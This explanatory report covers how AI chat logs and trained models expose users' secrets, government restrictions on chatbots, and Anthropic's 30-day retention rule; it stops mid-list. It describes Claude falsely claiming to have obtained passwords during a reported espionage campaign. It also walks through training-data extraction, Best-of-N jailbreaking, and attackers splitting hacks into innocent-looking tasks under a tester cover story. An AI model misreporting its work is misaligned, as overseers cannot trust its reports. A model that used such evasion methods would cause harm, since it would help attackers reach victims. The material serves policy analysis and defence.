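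Differentially private training caps how far each example can move the model's parameters and adds random noise to each adjustment. Carlini and colleagues found that this cut the exposure of a planted nine-digit number from 31 bits, an estimate just above the theoretical maximum, to between 1 and 3 bits. Even noise too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee stopped extraction. The models trained this way made worse predictions and took 10 to 100 times as long to train.

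*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained entirely with differential privacy. According to the paper, applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning is not enough, because this leaves the earlier training data unprotected. The paper also reports that a gap in quality remains between this model and those trained without differential privacy.

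*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured part of that gap by checking the facts in models' answers. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as the largest GPT-2 from 2019 (39.1%) and well below Gemma 3 1B (50.4%), an ordinary Google model of the same size. Gemma 3 is also newer, so the privacy method may not explain the whole difference. A commercial provider would be reluctant to accept such a large drop in accuracy. It could limit the drop by using differential privacy only when training on users' chats, which would protect the chats but not the rest of the training data.

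### Refusing to repeat training text

Providers can also train a model not to reveal private details. Szep and colleagues trained models on pairs of texts, one with personal details and one with the details masked, and rewarded the masked version. After this training, a model with 8 billion parameters reproduced 3 names when given a first-letter hint, down from 48, the largest reduction in their tests. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the number fell by only about a third.

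Chat training may hide a secret without removing it. In 2023, OpenAI's chat training made memorized text much harder to extract from ChatGPT, until Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that got the model to output it. In other models, fine-tuning has weakened the effects of such training.

A provider could instead block any output that matches its training text. To do this for users' chats, it would need to keep and protect a searchable copy of them, or at least of their digital fingerprints. The filter could also reveal the secret. If a model freely wrote stories about Copper Kestrel and Copper Falcon but cut off every sentence containing Copper Heron, an attacker would have good reason to think the name was real.

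### Deleted chats and unlearning

Each training example slightly changes many of a model's parameters, and later examples change the same parameters again. No part of the model corresponds to the official's chat, so the provider cannot find the chat and erase it. The only certain way to remove it is to retrain the model without the chat, which is far too expensive to do every time a user deletes a conversation.

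*Machine unlearning* tries to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. Szep and colleagues tested a method that trains the model to give lower probabilities to the words it should forget. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it reduced the number of names reproduced after a first-letter hint from about 46 to 29. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the number rose slightly, from 48 to 51, and the quality score for the follow-up plans fell from 0.74 to 0.64. The researchers tested names other than those they had trained the model to forget, so the experiment measured whether unlearning some names protects others. A provider removing one chat would target its exact words, which may work better.

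The best methods in the study reduced direct memorization of names by only about 40%, averaged over several training runs of the smaller model.

Unlearning also requires the provider to know what the model should forget. The provider would have to process a deletion request before erasing the chat, or keep the deleted text until the unlearning was finished. Unlearning cannot change copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

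### The model compared with the stored logs

An intelligence service with the provider's stored logs could look up the official's account or search for "Copper Heron". It would find the whole email, with its date and everything else the official had asked. If the name was not there, the service would learn that too. The table compares this with what the service could get from a trained model.

| | Stored logs | Trained model |
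|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An intrusion, an insider or a legal demand | An ordinary account, or a downloaded copy |
| Finding an unknown code name | Read the official's chats | Very unlikely after one mention |
| Checking a suspected code name | A search gives a clear answer | Weak evidence at best |
| Bulk collection | Whole conversations, often with names | Fragments, mostly of public text |
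| False results | Few | Often half or more of the best candidates |
| Chance of detection | Access records and large transfers may give the thief away | Low, unless the number of queries stands out |
| After the user deletes the chat | Gone once the provider has erased every copy | Anything memorized remains |

The difference is even greater for bulk collection. Nasr and colleagues estimated that a well-funded attacker could extract about a gigabyte of training text from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has told a court that it holds tens of billions of conversations. If it holds 20 billion and they average 2 kilobytes each, the archive contains 40 terabytes, or 40,000 times as much text, all of it from conversations. De-identifying conversations before training would also make text extracted from the model less likely to reveal who wrote it.

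For now, an intelligence service that could get either the logs or the model would nearly always choose the logs. The model becomes more attractive when the logs no longer exist, or when the service has its own copy and can query it for years without anyone noticing. The service may also return to an old model once it has better extraction methods, as the Army's analysts returned to old telegrams.

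The risk is probably greatest when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own records. A ministry that trained an assistant on a few thousand staff emails would create conditions like those of the phone-number test, with a small data set, several training passes and many colleagues who know how the emails usually begin. Anyone with access to the assistant could then try to extract secrets from emails they had no permission to open.

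## Government rules: DeepSeek bans, officials' uploads and separate systems

Many governments have kept DeepSeek off official computers since early 2025, partly because Chinese law could compel the company to hand over stored conversations. They have found it harder to control what officials type into the chatbots they permit.

### DeepSeek's terms and China's intelligence law

Under its privacy policy, updated on 10 February, DeepSeek (2026) stores users' personal data in China. It keeps what they type for as long as they have an account, and longer if it has a legal obligation or a business interest such as improving its services. It may train models on the text, and may share it with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary.

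Apart from the storage location, these terms resemble American ones. OpenAI also keeps saved chats until the user deletes them and gives data to the authorities when the law requires it. DeepSeek's December 2024 policy did not say where it stored data, and a version for European users first did so in February 2025, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. Users' data goes directly to servers in China, without passing through a European subsidiary.

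Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted places, question people, and read or collect files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*.

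Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 matters. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's obligations ill-defined and open-ended. Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2024 that foreigners read too much into the article, which is closer to a general principle than a specific power. But he thought this made little practical difference because Chinese authorities could get the data anyway. That seems right, since DeepSeek could not challenge a demand in an independent court and its users would probably never learn of the demand.

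Chinese law can also affect American companies. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that newer Chinese laws give the state more grounds to access data that US firms hold in China, and may compel those firms' Chinese employees to help its intelligence services. An American provider with engineers in China therefore has some of the same exposure as DeepSeek, depending on what data those engineers can access.

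### The restrictions on DeepSeek

The table shows what governments did and why. Most of it comes from Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), which carried a list compiled by Reuters.

| Government | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Blocked the app | Too little information about its use of personal data |
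| Australia, February 2025 | Banned it from all government devices | Security risk |
| Taiwan, February 2025 | Banned government departments from using it | Security risk; censorship; data could end up in China |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Several ministries blocked it; the privacy regulator suspended new downloads until late April | Data collection; breaches of privacy rules |
| India, February 2025 | Finance ministry asked staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT | Confidentiality of government documents |
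| Germany, June 2025 | A data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Data safety |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Banned public bodies from using any DeepSeek service | Data security |
| Netherlands, by July 2025 | Banned civil servants from using the app | Policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme |
| United States, July 2026 | Ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products | Chinese state access to data; possible flaws in the models |

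Some of these are ordinary privacy cases. DeepSeek admitted to South Korea's regulator that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law, and South Korea let downloads resume after the company made changes. The Dutch reason, by contrast, concerns hacking by the Chinese state and would apply however well DeepSeek behaved.

American states acted before the federal government. By mid-February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek, and Virginia also kept it off the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

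The federal order, from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is dated 24 July 2026 but became public only on 19 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it at length. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, unless they obtain an exception, which they had 60 days to request. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public. The order does not apply to national security systems, which a December 2025 law had already dealt with, or to private businesses and individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) pointed out. Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security.

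DeepSeek also publishes the parameters of its models, and an agency that runs a copy on its own servers sends nothing to China. The order still bans products built on those copies. DHS's concern about Chinese servers doesn't apply to them, so this part of the ban rests on the department's statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Someone could hide harmful behaviour in a model, and testers might miss it. But if the aim is to keep conversations away from foreign services, a DeepSeek model on an isolated government server would be safer than an American chatbot that stores every chat until the user deletes it.

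### Whether the Chinese state has read DeepSeek conversations

The DHS order describes what could happen to users' data, not what has happened. Other evidence is suggestive at best.

In February 2025 security researchers found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's login page that could send some login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company barred from operating in the United States (Fortune, 2025). They saw no such transfers when they tested the page from North America, but could not rule them out for other users. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator said that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. ByteDance is a private company, and DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve its app.

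That June a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus. The official made no evidence public.

Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese intelligence service has read a DeepSeek conversation, but this is weak reassurance because the law requires companies to keep requests for such data secret. A government can reasonably ban DeepSeek from its own devices without knowing whether this has happened, because its staff can use other chatbots. The American ban may have affected agencies very little. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public sign that any of the 102 agencies it covers had been using DeepSeek.

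### How American providers look from abroad

Foreign governments can make a similar argument about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners outside the country. A special court approves the procedures each year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The government reported 291,824 targets for 2024. The law defines communications companies broadly enough that it probably covers AI providers, but the government has not said whether it has used section 702 to get chatbot conversations.

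Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. In criminal investigations, the act lets US authorities with a valid warrant or court order obtain data that an American company controls, wherever the company keeps it. A European ministry that pays OpenAI to store its chats in Europe may get faster service or comply more easily with European law, but the CLOUD Act still applies to those chats. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened.

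In 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States. It found that American surveillance law, including section 702, went further than necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it. A new agreement followed in 2023, with a US court to review complaints, and a lower EU court upheld the agreement in September 2025.

American law restrains the government in ways that Chinese law does not. Companies can contest demands for data in court, as Yahoo did in 2008 under the law that preceded section 702, though it lost. The government also publishes annual surveillance figures. But these restraints mainly protect Americans. For a European trade official negotiating with Washington, an American provider's archive is a more immediate worry than DeepSeek's. India's finance ministry was therefore consistent in telling its staff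 to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

### The CISA director's uploads

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects US civilian government networks and reviews requests for exceptions to the DeepSeek ban. Madhu Gottumukkala became its acting director in May 2025 and obtained special permission to use ChatGPT, which CISA's parent department, DHS, blocked for other staff. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that he had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025.

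The documents were marked "for official use only", but none was classified, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. Sensors that detect government files leaving the network flagged the uploads several times in early August 2025, according to Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT*. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reported that DHS then reviewed whether the uploads had exposed federal information.

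CISA said Gottumukkala had last used ChatGPT in mid-July under a temporary exception, which is hard to reconcile with alerts in August. Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to him about the uploads and the review on 5 February. Later that month DHS moved him to another job and named a new acting director, but did not publicly give the uploads as the reason. The review's findings do not appear to be public.

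Deleting the chats that August would probably not have removed them from OpenAI's storage, because a court order then required the company to keep conversations that consumers deleted. An intelligence service would learn little from a few contracting documents, except perhaps which suppliers to attack. The sensors detected the uploads only because the files crossed a government network. DHS would not have detected them if an official had photographed the same pages and sent them to ChatGPT from a personal phone.

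### How often people enter sensitive material

Other agencies had already banned public chatbots. In 2024 the US National Archives, which oversees the government's records, barred its staff from using ChatGPT for work, partly because it feared that their prompts would train the model and turn up in other people's answers, according to Federal News Network. The extraction experiments suggest that text someone types once is unlikely to resurface this way. The stored copy is the greater risk, and its severity depends on what people type.

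In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues studied conversations with OpenAI's models from WildChat, a dataset collected by giving people free access in exchange for their chats. They found personally identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People pasted in whole letters, forms or files to get help with the text, including any personal details they contained. Tools that search for names and numbers missed much of the sensitive content, such as accounts of drug use or sexual preferences.

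WildChat's users were not a representative sample, and they may have been more careful because they knew researchers would collect their chats. OpenAI's own data gives a better idea of scale. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists and OpenAI staff, automatically classified about a million messages and put 1.9% of them in a category for relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT users were then sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share comes to nearly 50 million a day.

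Evidence about workplaces is poorer. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries, led by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, nearly half of the employees who used AI at work admitted breaking their employer's rules on it, for instance by putting company information into public tools. These self-reports could be too high or too low. Firms that sell software to prevent leaks publish more precise figures, but they count different things and benefit if customers are alarmed. Harmonic Security found sensitive data in 8.5% of employees' prompts in late 2024, while Cyberhaven classed 34.8% of the corporate data that employees put into AI tools as sensitive in 2025.

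No public study seems to have measured how often government officials put work material into AI chatbots, but a few of their chats are public. Journalists at Cascade PBS used records requests to get the ChatGPT logs of city officials in Washington state. CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) reports that the officials had used ChatGPT to draft emails to residents, mayoral letters, speeches and policy documents.

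US agencies had more than 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each user sent one prompt per working day, and the share containing sensitive material were a tenth of what Harmonic found, they would still send about 29,000 sensitive prompts a day.

### Systems built for government

Providers now sell governments versions of their chatbots that keep conversations apart from the public's. They differ in how far the separation goes.

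| Service | Where it runs | Who can use it | Training on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ChatGPT | OpenAI's systems | Anyone | On unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Gov (January 2025) | The agency's own area of Microsoft's cloud | That agency's staff | No |
| Claude Gov (June 2025) | Classified networks | People who work with classified information | Not unless the customer agrees |
| GenAI.mil (December 2025) | A cloud approved for sensitive but unclassified military data | Military personnel, and the defence department's civilian staff and contractors | Not for public models |

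Agencies that use ChatGPT Gov manage their own security and decide how long to keep chats, so a break-in at OpenAI's consumer service would not expose those chats. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and later added other companies' models. More than a million people had used it by February 2026. Claude Gov is more isolated because it runs on networks that are not connected to the public internet. The Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic's products in early 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use them.

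In May 2024, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies, an early example of this kind of isolation. The model could read the files analysts gave it but could not learn from them, which removes the risk of a secret passing into a later model's parameters. The isolated network also stops outsiders from querying the model.

Separation depends on the people who maintain the system as well as on the network. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work. The report did not show that anyone had stolen data, but an agency that compared only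 contract terms on storage and training would have missed the problem.

Many federal workers use ordinary business versions instead. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, arranged for them to get ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini for a dollar or less per agency. The terms keep their chats out of training, but that protects the chats less than a separate network would. Government services also gather their users' prompts in one place, as Johnson observed of the military's version of Gemini, so they need short retention periods at least as much as public services do.

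None of these systems covers what a cleared employee does at home. A naval officer may use GenAI.mil for every work task and still ask ChatGPT about their marriage or mortgage on a private account. A foreign intelligence service trying to recruit the officer may find those conversations more useful than the work documents.

Fitness apps have already caused this kind of problem. In January 2018 a map published by Strava, which records runs and bike rides, showed the outlines of military bases where soldiers had exercised. In 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde used bodyguards' Strava accounts to trace the movements of several presidents they protected, though the bodyguards had disclosed nothing from their work systems. A chat history contains far more than running routes, and employers have little legal power over how staff use chatbots in their own time.

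### Prompts that governments must keep

Public-records laws, by contrast, require agencies to preserve evidence of how they reached decisions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, explains when this requirement covers prompts and replies. Using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if the agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes. Replies that nobody acts on, and logs that an employee keeps only as a reminder, probably do not count.

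In the guidance's example, an employee asks a chatbot questions for a policy paper, keeps the log in case it is useful, and then changes topic without sharing any of it. The log is probably not a record. If the agency's security staff later copied an employee's log to investigate misuse, that copy would be a record. An agency can discard records needed for less than 180 days as soon as it no longer needs them. It can also destroy a record used only to produce a later one once the later one exists.

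Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their AI use. The objection is strong where a chatbot has shaped a decision and the final document doesn't show it. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for the president's own chatbot conversations on similar grounds.

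Keeping fewer prompts reduces counterintelligence risk, since the OPM theft showed what can happen to files that a government must keep. Publishing prompts is also risky because anyone can request public records, including a person acting for a foreign service. US law forbids intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments or their representatives, but that rule does not apply to city halls in Washington state.

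However, the federal guidance limits only what the agency keeps. Text on a third-party platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily something the agency has "received" under the guidance, so the agency may have no duty to save it. The provider still stores the text under its own retention rules. If a US trade official drafted a negotiating position in a consumer chatbot and never copied it into an official system, historians and congressional investigators might find no trace of it, while someone who hacked the provider could read the whole exchange.

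Indiana is stricter. State policy forbids employees to use personal AI accounts for work, and any work they do through one still creates public records, according to the Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management*. This gives the public a claim to the conversation, but the state can enforce it only if it knows the account exists.

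## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models so it could search conversations with them for signs of spying and crime.

### What the rule requires

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers a covered model. The rule began with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, and it also applies to later models that Anthropic adds to its list. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

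Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected organisations that had arranged ZDR for the API, for Claude Code, or for Claude bought through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the technology research firm Forrester, pointed out that the rule overrode signed agreements and gave customers no way to opt out. They could keep ZDR only by using older models in a workspace with no access to the new ones.

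Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic had always kept the results of its safety classifiers, and it could keep text where the law required it or to combat misuse.

Anthropic holds the logs of customers who buy from it directly. The logs of customers who use Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's equivalent stay in Amazon's or Google's cloud, so a break-in at Anthropic would not expose them.

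Anthropic says none of its staff can read the logs by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The original wording, in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* from June, was stricter and allowed access only if a conversation was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. It also described tools that stop reviewers from exporting, copying or downloading text. The current page mentions neither the "serious harm" threshold nor those tools, though Anthropic may still use both.

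Anthropic automatically deletes conversations after 30 days, except those that its systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum. Neither page limits how long Anthropic can keep the excepted conversations. The limit for flagged consumer chats is two years.

### Changes between June and November 2026

Three days after the release, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with the retention rule still in force. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned readers in those professions that the rule still applied.

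Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike the rule, and that the company might lose business if competitors did not adopt a similar one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. OpenAI announced on 19 August that it would keep offering ZDR. Anthropic said on 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR until it finished a system that keeps the logs in storage the customer controls.

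The 30-day rule is still the default, although *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) made it sound as if Anthropic had abandoned it entirely. Anthropic decides who is eligible for the exemption and can withdraw it. The exemption covers Fable but not Mythos, and only for customers' own internal applications, except that Anthropic lets some products built on Claude offer it to their business customers. The company added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to its list on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's replacement system had reached public beta by 25 November.

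### Misuse that one request does not show

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can check each request as it arrives but cannot compare it with requests from a week earlier. Anthropic argues that checking requests individually misses several kinds of attack.

In *Best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request that the model refuses. If the model refuses 99.5% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 tries works is about 92%. Someone who read all 500 requests together would recognise the attack, but a provider could also detect it without the text by counting flagged requests per account, and Anthropic kept classifier results even under zero data retention (ZDR). The text becomes useful if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts or the classifier misses most of them.

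The case for keeping text is stronger when each question is innocent on its own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might ask either question, so neither question alone would justify a flag from a classifier.

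Stolen credentials are also a problem, because a thief using a bank's API key looks like the bank. The provider can notice the theft only if it knows how the bank normally behaves. Unusual volumes or locations might reveal a careless thief without anyone reading the conversations, but a careful one would imitate the bank's usual traffic.

OpenAI accepts most of this argument. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks may become visible only across multiple interactions. The two companies mainly disagree about whether the provider has to hold the text.

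### The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025

The best-known example is a campaign by what Anthropic believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks, a handful of them successful, on about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

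The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software then split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80–90% of the work. Typically, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

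Anthropic's systems detected the campaign's sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Its investigators spent the next ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and notifying victims. From the records, they could see which jobs Claude had done and where people had stepped in. Claude had copied databases, sorted the stolen material by its value to an intelligence service and written notes so that other operators could take over. It had also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Investigators could not have learned most of this, or told a victim what the hackers had reached, from classifier scores alone.

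Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. The company has said only that the hackers' cover story let them avoid notice long enough to launch the campaign.

Thirty days of logs would probably have been enough to detect the campaign, which at its peak made several requests per second, but might not have been enough to trace its beginning. If investigators preserved an account's logs on the day they detected the campaign, they would have had the previous 30 days. If they found an account ten days after that, its logs would have reached back only 20 days before detection.

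The campaign is also weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. Anthropic caught it nine months before the rule existed, using records it already kept, and does not say that any of the accounts had ZDR. The case shows that logs are useful, but not that Anthropic needed to keep them for customers with ZDR.

No one else can check Anthropic's account against the logs. Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

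### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several lasted for weeks:

- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
- A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between keys to hide its requests among those of the rightful owners.
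- A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals.

Thirty days covers cases of this length, although the activist's first requests would have begun to expire just as the campaign ended.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and used a ZDR service to hide what they typed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through companies with ZDR.

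This is the best published evidence for the rule, because ZDR kept investigators from seeing what they were looking for. However, the first clue came from a classifier checking a single request, and that kind of check works under ZDR. Investigators also got information from accounts outside the ZDR service that the developers had used to access Claude.

Almost all of the misuse in the September report involved older or smaller models, which the 30-day rule does not cover. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was an attempt by the Chinese company Zhipu to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Zhipu gave up and moved to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic credits its cyber safeguards for this and does not mention retention. Anthropic can fairly reply that it shouldn't wait for a serious attack with its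 strongest model before it starts keeping records.

### What the logs reveal about states

Searching conversations for foreign spies is counterintelligence work. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine's government and armed forces. The company says its attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group with ties to Russian intelligence, and that it shared its findings with the authorities. In another investigation, its staff searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science.

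The September report also shows how much a foreign company can learn from stored conversations. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work, so the customers' secrets reached an American company. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from an IT worker handling a Russian defence agency's data, which included working credentials for a government database.

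These users had no way of knowing who would receive their text. Anthropic found some state secrets while looking for misuse. A Chinese intelligence service that obtained an American provider's logs could expect to find similar material about the United States and its allies. Anthropic's discovery is stronger evidence that chat logs are valuable to spies than the hypothetical examples officials usually give.

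The evidence comes from a company with a commercial interest in exposing its Chinese rivals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week. Their accusation supports the general charge but not the details about individual users.

### What banks, law firms and hospitals objected to

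Anthropic consulted more than 100 organisations about the rule, including the largest US banks. Many accepted that logs help to catch misuse but said they could not let Anthropic hold theirs. A bank that lets a new company hold its data has to notify its customers and change its contracts. Law firms and drug companies must control who reads privileged legal advice or drug-safety reports, so any person who checks a flagged conversation has to be one of their own staff.

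Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, according to Willing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI models' abilities with puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the logs would have contained its secret questions.

Willing also writes that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates European privacy law. This overstates the law, which allows companies to store personal data if they have a valid reason and protect it. The firms' contracts and duties of confidentiality are probably the greater obstacle.

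Forrester raised a different worry, that safety monitoring and government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". It pointed out that the 30-day period matches a White House order under which companies may voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The match looks like a coincidence, because that order concerns access to models, not customers' conversations.

Legal compulsion is still a risk. The 2025 order that stopped OpenAI from deleting conversations did not affect API customers with zero data retention, but a similar order against Anthropic today could cover a bank's conversations with Fable and keep them stored for years.

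### OpenAI's commitment and its exception

OpenAI promised eligible API customers that it would not keep their prompts or outputs and that its staff could not read them. It is developing a system, Private Safety Processing, that would look for patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. Axios reported that the promise does not cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT.

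OpenAI's API documentation contains a broader exception called *Safety Retention*. As of June 2026, OpenAI reserved the right to make models "ineligible for Zero Data Retention" (ZDR) for specific customers, after notifying them in writing, if this was reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It could then keep content that its classifiers flagged as a possible violation, and its staff could read that content. In September, after OpenAI had renewed its public commitment to ZDR, the consultancy IntuitionLabs still listed Safety Retention among the provisions that can override ZDR.

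The clause is much narrower than Anthropic's rule, which stores everything that customers without an exemption send to the covered models. But the clause is useful only after OpenAI has become suspicious, and OpenAI cannot use it to recover what the customer sent before then. The notice to the customer lets a company cancel a stolen key, but it also alerts an intelligence service that is using the customer as a front, giving it a reason to leave.

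### What 30 days adds to exposure and to detection

Keeping logs for longer gives investigators more data to work with, but it also increases the amount that thieves could steal. The table is based on the assumptions that traffic is steady and that investigators begin on the last day of a campaign. The first two campaigns are the same length as the ShinyHunters and activist cases, and the three-month one is hypothetical.

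| Logs kept for | Days of conversations in a one-off theft | Share of a three-week campaign still on record | Share of a one-month campaign | Share of a three-month campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 7 | 33% | 23% | 8% |
| 14 days | 14 | 67% | 47% | 16% |
| 30 days | 30 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 90 days | 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A 30-day period fits the cases Anthropic has described quite well if the aim is to reconstruct an entire campaign. Detecting one may require a much shorter period. A campaign that makes several requests per second would give a detection system ample data in seven days, and investigators could preserve the flagged accounts' data from then on.

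The customers who had ZDR chose it because their material was sensitive. A month of a bank's merger plans or a defence company's code may be worth more to an intelligence service than four years of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Fable can also work for days at a time across a company's documents and software, so its logs may hold far more than a person would type.

How much more an intruder could steal under the rule depends on their access. If they can copy stored files but not live traffic, they would get at least a month of a customer's conversations under the rule and none under zero data retention (ZDR). An intruder who reads live traffic for a year would get only 8% more under the rule than under ZDR.

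The case for keeping some text for a few weeks is good, but the case for taking zero data retention away from well-vetted organisations is weaker. Anthropic has in effect conceded this by exempting some of them since September. Its best remaining argument for including them is that thieves would particularly want the keys of large, trusted companies. But the temporary exemption leaves some of those customers without the monitoring meant to catch such thefts.

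Several figures that would help to judge the rule do not appear to be public:

- how long the 2025 espionage campaign ran before Anthropic noticed it
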